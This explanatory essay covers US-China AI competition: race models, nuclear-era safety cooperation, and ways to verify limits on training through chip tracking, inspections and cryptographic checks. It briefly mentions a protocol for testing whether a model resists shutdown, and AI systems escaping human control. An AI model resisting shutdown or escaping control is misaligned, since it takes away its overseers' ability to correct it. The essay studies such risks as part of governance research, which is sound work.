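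Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies the race between companies. In his main scenario, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three accepted the same limit on the share of computing power they spend on research, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from another group's scenario.

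Each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less than it does. On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race.

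### When falling behind is more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap always makes the leader safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the effect depends on how hostile the rivals are and how large the gap is. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and choose whether to deploy it now or wait until they understand its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will cut safety, so the shared danger falls if it catches up.

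This makes it harder to judge how a lead of six to nine months affects safety. The lead could be large enough to discourage China from gambling, or just small enough to make a gamble attractive.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can fail to reduce the total risk, or even increase it. A state may avoid a dangerous technology until researchers make it somewhat safer, and then decide the remaining risk is worth taking. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the total risk.

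Experimental evidence fits part of this account. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple game. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. People playing a game have much less to lose than governments do, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a president would act.

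Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply a similar model to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations can follow:

- Both states pause because racing is too dangerous, whatever the other does.
- Both race because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than a catastrophe.
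- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in a stag hunt.
- The leader pauses but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

The second situation is most likely when the two states are almost level. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain less and when it is moderately uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control is rising and could make a moratorium rational. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Much of the paper's evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which show the fears of researchers and voters rather than those of the two governments, on which a moratorium depends.

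### Restraint without a treaty

Most of these models let each player choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the companies face a risk of disaster whenever the leader's capabilities exceed that knowledge. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader eventually pauses out of self-interest until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable.

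Restraint is more likely when safety progresses faster or companies are more patient, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowing more about rivals was dangerous, because the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they learn except by cutting safety at the start. Governments and companies make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to a long competition. The older result may still apply to a final sprint.

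Gan considers a more extreme kind of openness, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about building more capable AI. No company can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But real open-source releases come late and leave much of the research private. They also make dangerous knowledge available to anyone who wants it, a risk that a model of a few rival companies omits.

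### Is "race" the right word?

Critics have argued for years that describing AI as a race is inaccurate and could help create the competition it describes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. They suggested describing AI in ways that would encourage collaboration.

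Later that year, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding criticised the investor Kai-Fu Lee for exaggerating China's strengths. For example, China had announced a $150 billion fund for its chip industry, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014. They also worried that a Cold War mindset would lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early.

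Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project. American companies have cited China when asking for government contracts or lighter regulation. According to a *New Yorker* report cited in the article, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

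The article also gives some evidence that talk of a race affects China. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a later meeting in Shanghai said the plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

Those who see a race reply that China's ambitions are real. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* calls AI an existential priority for the Communist Party and warns that China could overtake the United States in applying it. China's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. If Epoch AI is right that Chinese models trail by about seven months, China is a close competitor whatever its plans emphasise.

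As critics say, Chinese policy has focused on using AI in the economy, and American officials who assume that China is racing to build AGI may misjudge what it would agree to. But the two countries do compete over models, chips and military uses of AI, and describing that competition differently would not end it.

Talk of a race can be self-fulfilling if the rivalry is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, so changing those expectations makes no difference. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other, so a government that keeps hearing that its rival is determined to win may decide to race when it would otherwise have held back. The more dangerous someone thinks advanced AI is, the more reason they have to be careful about calling its development a race.

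### What nuclear rivals shared

The United States and the Soviet Union shared some ideas about preventing nuclear accidents while they competed to build more weapons. One was the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described American safeguards against unauthorised use, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. American scientists also discussed such safeguards with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, though it is hard to know how much it learned from the Americans.

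The United States benefited from locks on Soviet nuclear weapons even if it received nothing in return, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. American officials could also explain the principle without giving away the design, and a lock did not make a Soviet bomb more powerful.

Cooperation on civilian reactors went further after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. In 1989 reactor operators from both sides of the Cold War founded an association whose members review each other's plants and keep the results confidential.

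Other attempts to share nuclear safety technology were less successful. In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists reportedly asked for help with locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and the Clinton administration declined. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended soon afterwards, amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. A Chinese AI laboratory might have the same worry about American safety software.

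The main argument for sharing also applies to AI. If a Chinese system that escaped human control could harm Americans, the United States would gain from better Chinese precautions, and vice versa. Sharing may be easier with AI, because companies and universities already publish much of their safety research.

But safety and capability are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear weapons. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Private companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, so governments would need their cooperation. The nuclear precedent also did not involve restraint. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s, long after the United States and the Soviet Union had begun to discuss safety.

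A leader could also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side would lose by ending it. But when the prize for leading is large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. An American offer would also have to overcome the view in Washington that China's access to American technology is itself the danger.

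Some topics are safer to share than others. In 2025, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to cause harm. They found that shared protocols and verification methods may be suitable areas for cooperation between rivals.

A shared protocol for testing whether a model resists shutdown would let each country examine its own systems without showing them to the other. Detailed methods for making a model follow complicated instructions would be riskier to share, because they could improve a rival's products and weapons. Verification tools are also well suited to joint work because both countries would have to trust them, which is more likely if their own scientists helped design them.

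## Could each country check that the other keeps its word?

Rivals have little reason to limit themselves unless each can tell whether the other is doing the same. A hotline is easy to check, but if the United States and China agreed to limit the training of advanced AI, neither could currently be confident of catching a determined cheat. Researchers have worked out most of the steps for checking such a limit, and some think a few years of serious effort would make verification possible. Nearly all their plans involve counting and inspecting AI chips, which are much harder to copy or hide than software.

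### The transparency-security trade-off

States have seldom agreed to limit their weapons, although arms races are expensive for everyone. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections open enough to reveal cheating may also expose the inspected state's secrets or weaknesses.

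Their model has one state that might arm and another that might inspect it. By avoiding an arms race the two save an amount S, which the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance. Secret arming costs k, succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and brings a gain G if it does. Inspectors detect an unfinished effort with probability τ, and a finished weapon becomes known anyway. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state will keep its promise if

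[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If λ is 0.2, G is 20, S is 5 and k is 1, inspectors need a 50% chance of detection. If the gain from cheating rises to 25, they need 75%. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

That is the minimum level of inspection. There is also a maximum, above which the inspecting state would gain more by using what it had learned to arm itself or attack than by keeping the agreement. If the maximum in this example were 60%, the first agreement would be possible but the second agreement would not, even though both states would save by making that one.

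Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough information without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to conceal. They could not agree on aircraft, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were.

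Iraq had the worst outcome of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and inspections of these places would have revealed how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

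The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory, so the two sides settled for narrower ones. At a missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Much of the research on verifying AI agreements aims to develop something similar.

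### Why AI looked like a hard case

In 2020 and 2021, AI seemed to have every feature that makes this trade-off severe. Coe and Vaynman expected the most trouble with capabilities that are small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to civilian products. For example, they said cyber weapons were harder to limit than warships. GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, would have fitted on an ordinary hard drive, and anyone with the file could have copied it.

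Civilian and military uses were also hard to tell apart. Software that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car is similar to software that recognises soldiers for a drone. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for governments, which may want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. Even a thorough inspection of autonomous weapons might not help for long. An inspector could confirm that a drone needed human approval for each attack, but a software update could remove that requirement the next day.

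Inspecting an AI laboratory carries a further risk that inspecting a missile factory does not. An inspector with full access to the laboratory's computers might leave with a copy of the model, which could spread the capability that the agreement was meant to limit.

It is also harder to prove that something does not exist than that it does. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can show it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To show that it has no secret team or data centre, the state would have to provide a great deal of evidence, and some doubt would remain.

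### Monitoring the chips

The most influential answer came from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Training the most capable models took hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, running together for weeks or months. Shavit compared this with uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, yet international inspectors have long checked which a country is making.

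Chips are also easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own chip factories are a partial exception. Inspectors would need access to these factories, which would become more important as their output grew.

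MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, reduces the task to finding out where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. A full procedure would have five steps:

1. **Define the regulated training run.** The agreement sets a threshold, usually a number of arithmetic operations. It also has to say how to count later training of a finished model, or a company could split one large run into two smaller ones.
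2. **Declare chips and data centres.** Each government lists the AI chips on its territory, with their owners and locations.
3. **Check the declarations.** Inspectors compare the lists with chipmakers' sales records, electricity use and satellite images.
4. **Sample records on site.** Inspectors choose some of the declared chips and find out what they have been doing.
5. **Search for hidden sites.** Intelligence agencies, satellites and informants look for data centres that nobody declared.

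Public information already helps with the third step. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it searched only for large sites and had no government help.

For the fourth step, Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript, and check that the training described in the transcript would have produced that snapshot. A snapshot without a valid transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run.

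Inspectors would not have to examine many chips. If a country had a million chips and used 32,000 of them for a banned training run, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of the 32,000 about 96% of the time. This works only if the country has declared all its chips and nobody has tampered with the snapshots.

### How visible is a large training run?

Biden's 2023 order set the threshold for companies to report a training run at 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that time, might deliver an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its rated maximum. One chip would then need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to complete a run of that size, so about 32,000 chips could finish it in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

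These chips would need about 32 megawatts (MW), as much as 27,000 American homes, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of roughly 10 MW for 10,000 H100s. A newer Nvidia chip, the B200, does a little over twice as much work as the H100 and draws about 1.4 times the power. The table also shows what would happen if better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with a quarter of the operations.

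| Case | Operations | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| B200 | 10²⁶ | 14,000 | 20 MW |
| H100, better algorithms | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| B200, better algorithms | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |

Satellites can probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100 chips, but not those with 1,000 or 100. A data centre with 10,000 fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a data centre with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

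Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a fourfold gain in efficiency would take about 16 months. A developer could also use a quarter as many chips for a whole year. Combining the two would reduce the H100 site to about 2,000 chips and 2 MW.

Better algorithms would also take the run below the legal threshold, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already set very different limits. Two of them ban runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would need about 320,000 H100s for 90 days. The strictest, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), bans runs above 10²⁴, which would need only 320 H100s for the same period. Their treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent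 the premature development of superintelligence. It would move chips into monitored facilities and monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, because nobody could expect to spot a breach of such a low limit from space.

### What is ready, and what needs years of work?

In Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, researchers mostly from RAND describe six ways to oversee the use of thousands of chips over several months. They drew on 18 interviews with experts. In principle, each method could provide separate evidence that a country was complying:

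| Method | What it would do | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies in their accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Use spies and intercepted communications | Already exists |
| Security features in chips | Log what each chip has done | Some features exist, but hard security problems remain |
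| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with declared uses | Needs new devices and analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs new devices and trusted computers |

The methods that could start soonest depend on people, and Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work. A government might evade them by running a secret project with a small, loyal staff. The technical methods could eventually be more reliable, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

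Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the timing. They think engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused effort. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and customers would have to replace their old ones. They judge that rules for computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verifiability to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

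That estimate dates from July 2025, and neither government appears to have begun work on the scale it assumes, so the five years have probably not started.

Security features inside chips are also hard to trust. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation, but a Chinese government worried about backdoors is unlikely to accept the use of American chips to monitor its compliance. Simpler devices outside the chip are easier for both sides to examine or build together.

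Harack and colleagues' main proposal for protecting secrets uses cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code computed from a piece of data. It does not reveal the data, but the owner can use it later to prove that the data has not changed. The check would work roughly like this:

1. While a developer's chips are running, monitoring equipment records commitments to the code, the data and the model.
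2. The developer sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the commitments.
4. They run the other country's secret tests and release only the results.

The neutral data centre would be designed so that the inspecting country learned only whether the developer had followed the rules. But it would hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world, and both countries' intelligence services would want to break into it. Coe and Vaynman point to a warning precedent in Iraq, where the CIA penetrated international inspection teams.

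*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a computing cluster and the outside world as raw evidence of what the cluster has done. Checking one connection is simpler than checking thousands of chips, but the method does not detect undeclared computers.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing some verification methods on exported American chips first. Video inspections of data centres are fairly well established and intrusive mainly when inspectors set them up. Audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer would be new. Testing on exports would give the United States a reason to develop these methods before any treaty exists, but China might come to see them as instruments of the export controls it resents.

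### Can a cheat get around the monitoring?

Falling compute requirements weaken inspections of declared sites less than the table might suggest. Inspectors there check individual chips, so a smaller training run is not necessarily harder to detect. Shavit also expects the most advanced models, which society has had the least time to adapt to, to keep needing large numbers of chips. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, the only unmonitored chips would be those a country had hidden at the start, and these would gradually become obsolete.

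Those hidden chips are the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that about a million chips may have owners who can't be identified from public sources, enough for some 30 runs like the one in the example. They think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or more. The 32,000 chips in the example are within that range, so a government that tried hard enough might be able to hide even the most visible kind of H100 run.

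A cheat could also divide the work among many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume this will become practical, and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Hiding the example run in containers of 100 chips each would take about 320 containers. No container would look unusual, but the project would need more sites, connections and probably staff than a single data centre. That would give whistleblowers and spies more chances to expose it.

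Secrecy is a more political obstacle, because the American and Chinese armed forces will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites, or putting monitored chips in sealed containers that an army could move to undisclosed locations. Governments may prefer to exempt military data centres, but that would be a large exemption, especially in China, where official policy is to share AI technology between civilian and military users.

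Baker and colleagues warn that verification can itself cause harm by leaking trade secrets, hindering innovation or concentrating power in whoever controls the monitoring. They would limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Shavit likewise excluded personal computers from his system because policing them would mean surveillance of ordinary citizens.

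The objection that is hardest to answer is that once someone has trained a model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on far less powerful equipment. Monitoring large data centres can still reveal mass use, which takes thousands of chips, but not a small group using one copy for cyberattacks. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a banned training run before it finished, and an annual visit could come nine months after a 90-day run had ended.

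### Which promises need checking?

Some promises need almost no verification. The United States and China can test the incident channel by sending a message. They can do the same with the military crisis communications that they agreed to speed up in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Each country can confirm just as easily that the other has published a safety protocol or held a meeting. Harack and colleagues note that confidence-building measures are not generally meant to be verifiable, and can be useful when states have not agreed on stricter rules.

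A promise to report AI incidents would be harder to check, but not impossible. If an American model damaged a foreign network and the news came out months later, China would know it had received no warning. The risk of being embarrassed in this way might make both sides report the larger incidents.

Promises about human control of weapons are nearly impossible to verify. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. That understanding is probably less likely to hold than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, because automation can win ordinary battles.

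States have occasionally accepted serious limits without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union then built a huge secret biological weapons programme. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after its negotiators had solved the problem of verification, which took decades.

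Limits on training advanced AI would need verification at least as much as limits on chemical weapons did, because a secret breach might bring a decisive lead. Rules on testing models before release would be somewhat easier to verify, because a company that wants millions of customers cannot keep its product hidden. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the model a company tested was the one it released.

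Governments could avoid the problem of verification by not seeking an agreement. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that the United States might not need international cooperation on AI development if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved its lead. That plan would be risky with a lead of six to nine months, and it would do nothing about accidents in American laboratories.

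The two countries could do joint research without deciding any of this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published on 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, sets out three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Its authors, who include Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the American government to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin by trying to break each other's prototype monitoring devices in a laboratory that contains no secrets.
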